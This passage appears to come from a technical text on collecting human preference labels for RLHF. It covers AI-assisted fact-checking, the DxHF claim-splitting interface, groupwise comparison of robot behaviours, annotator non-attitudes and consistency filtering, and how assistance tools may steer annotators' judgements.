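The 0.7-point gain from adding notes to unaided checking could be due to chance differences between the batches of data. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues had trained a reward model on each batch and found differences of up to 0.6 points, only slightly less than that gain. The gain from the full protocol is much too large to explain this way, but the experiment can't show whether the search engines or the AI assistants produced it.

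The gain of 3.2 points is more likely to have come from annotators looking things up than from their adopting the assistants' opinions. In a related experiment, filtering the added data with AI judgements alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, so copying an AI model's verdicts probably wouldn't have produced the larger gain. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also missed most factual errors when they had little time to check, and several of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual accuracy, where checking helps most. The same tools would probably help less with judgements about tone or humour.

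### Breaking responses into claims

Even with a search engine, an annotator has to find the statements worth checking in two long texts. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 splits each response into short claims with one piece of information each, keeping the original wording where possible. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword.

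For the blood-pressure question, the interface might link "feeling well is a good sign" in response A to "high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms" in response B, under the keyword "symptoms". An annotator who simply read A and then B might not notice that these claims conflict. The full responses stay available, and annotators can open or close the list of claims.

Shi and colleagues tested the DxHF interface with 160 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant judged which response was more helpful in ten comparisons, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Half the participants used DxHF first. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, a statistically significant difference. Among people who did not report complete certainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, or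 five hours per thousand.

The 18 seconds may be a good use of time. If three people were each right 61.6% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right 67% of the time. The two extra people would probably spend more than 18 seconds in total, since the researchers excluded anyone who took less than 10 seconds per comparison.

But "accuracy" here means agreement with earlier choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, who could have been wrong. The study also used only ten comparisons, so a few doubtful reference answers could change the result. The researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs that differed greatly in length, so the study provides little evidence about the hardest judgements.

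A smaller study with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% for the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the relevance shading. With only 108 judgements per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, because it splits the text into a list of claims. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without forming an impression of the whole text.

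### Comparing groups of robot behaviours

In robot control, the difficulty is the number of behaviours to compare. In an early interface for pairwise preferences, people watched two short clips of a simulated agent and pressed a key to choose one, with separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell". Many later interfaces for text have dropped the distinction between those two answers.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes a newer alternative called interactive groupwise comparison. The software clusters similar movements and arranges the clusters around a circular chart. Lines across the chart mark suggested comparisons and the choices already made. The annotator selects two groups, watches them side by side and chooses the better one. The system then samples pairs from the two groups to train the reward model.

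One choice between two groups of five can stand for 25 pairwise choices. How well this works depends on the clustering, because the system applies the group preference to each sampled pair. If one robot in the preferred group walks well but falls at the end, some of the 25 pairs will have the wrong winner. As with InstructGPT's rankings, the pairs also aren't independent, so they give the reward model less information than 25 separate judgements would. The annotator can use the chart to inspect smaller groups, which reduces the risk of wrong labels but saves less work.

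The method suits robot movements because people can take in several at a glance. With ten long answers to a medical question, people would still have to read each one, and the important difference between answers on the same topic may be in a single sentence.

### When there may be no preference to record

Better layouts and tools help people express a judgement, but some people may not have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF datasets contain many of them, and place responses on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the annotator's values.

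Answers range from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing, to settled preferences, which reveal the most. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, fall in between and may change with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues treat mistakes such as misreading the scale separately, as measurement failures.

Researchers can check an annotator's consistency in four ways. They can ask the annotator to judge the same item again later, judge it with different wording, or judge a pair with the order reversed. They can also check whether the annotator takes a coherent position across related items. None of these checks would reveal that one annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

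Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

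The wide swings are real, but the classification is partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, so naturally all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges fell into that category. People also rated each reply as part of a conversation, and earlier messages may have changed what they wanted.

The second check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the first prompt also had a higher average rating (79.6 against 64.7). Annotators may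 reasonably have read the first as sabotage and the second as engineering.

#### What filtering removes

The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which uses no repeated items. For annotator $a$ and a theme $t$, such as child safety, the measure is

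$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings for random prompts}}$$

The researchers take a ratio well below 1 to indicate stable preferences and a ratio near 1 to indicate weak or absent ones. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about child safety at 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100. Another notices that two come from a worried parent and rates the five at 10, 20, 60, 90 and 100. The variances are 14 and 1,304. If the expected variance is 1,300 for both annotators, dividing by it gives ratios of 0.01 and 1.00. The second annotator looks as inconsistent as someone answering at random, though they may have read the prompts more carefully.

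The filter kept only the half of annotators below the median ratio. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. It also doesn't include a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would show how many borderline verdicts change just because the panel changes.

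The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The paper's abstract presents this as the effect of filtering, but if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, which is still a substantial change of policy. The filter removes mostly people with more permissive standards, and the data don't show that those standards are mistaken. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude a particular social group, but it could still exclude a minority opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

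#### Carelessness, ambiguity or ambivalence

Annotators can give inconsistent answers for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. A careless annotator will also fail on easy items and may answer unusually fast, so removing their labels makes sense. If the question is ambiguous, careful annotators will change their answers too, and the developer should rewrite it. For example, annotators asked which of two responses is "more helpful" to a user with high blood pressure may give different answers until the developer explains whether comforting the user counts as helping.

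Contradictions that come from real ambivalence are different, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for them. If two responses differ in score by 1, the model implies that an annotator will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Two independent choices by that annotator will then match in $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or 61%, of cases and contradict each other in the other 39%. Deleting those contradictions would make a weak preference look stronger than it is.

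Repeating some items is still a useful check on annotators' consistency and adds little work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, for a total of 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. But with 20 repeats, an estimated consistency of 80% could be off by about 18 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank conscientious annotators. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people can report having no view and the developer doesn't have to infer it.

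### When help becomes steering

A developer could also train annotators to answer as the preference model assumes. Some of this training would only help record their preferences more accurately, such as teaching them to ignore which side a response is on, apply one standard all day and use "much better" in the same way as their colleagues. Training them to give accuracy twice the weight of tone would also make their choices easier to predict, but the reward model would then learn the developer's priorities. That may be what the developer wants, and it is probably wise for medical questions, but the developer can't then cite the labels as evidence that people prefer accuracy.

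The same distinction applies to assistance from AI models, which can give the annotator a fact to weigh, such as a search result about the symptoms of high blood pressure, or guidance on how to weigh it, such as a note that the best answer should be reassuring. The notes in Liu and colleagues' second condition could do either, since they covered both the kind of task and what a good answer should contain. DxHF leaves the choice to the annotator, but if it printed B's claim about symptoms in pale grey, the annotator might skip the most important sentence in the two responses. Shi and colleagues keep the full text available because the language model behind the highlights could introduce its own bias.

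Suggested answers carry a greater risk. Kern and colleagues warn that people who review an AI model's labels may rely on them instead of judging independently. If they do, a reward model trained on the reviewed labels partly learns to reproduce the AI model's labels, even though the data is treated as human feedback.

Higher agreement between annotators doesn't show whether assistance has helped them or steered them. Shi and colleagues found that DxHF made people's answers more alike, which could happen because everyone understood the responses better or because everyone followed the same highlights. A developer could tell the difference by deliberately highlighting the wrong claims in a few comparisons where the right answer is known. If annotators follow the highlights instead of choosing correctly, the highlights are influencing their judgement and not just helping them read. Recording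 answers before and after the assistance appears would also show which judgements it changed, though people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.
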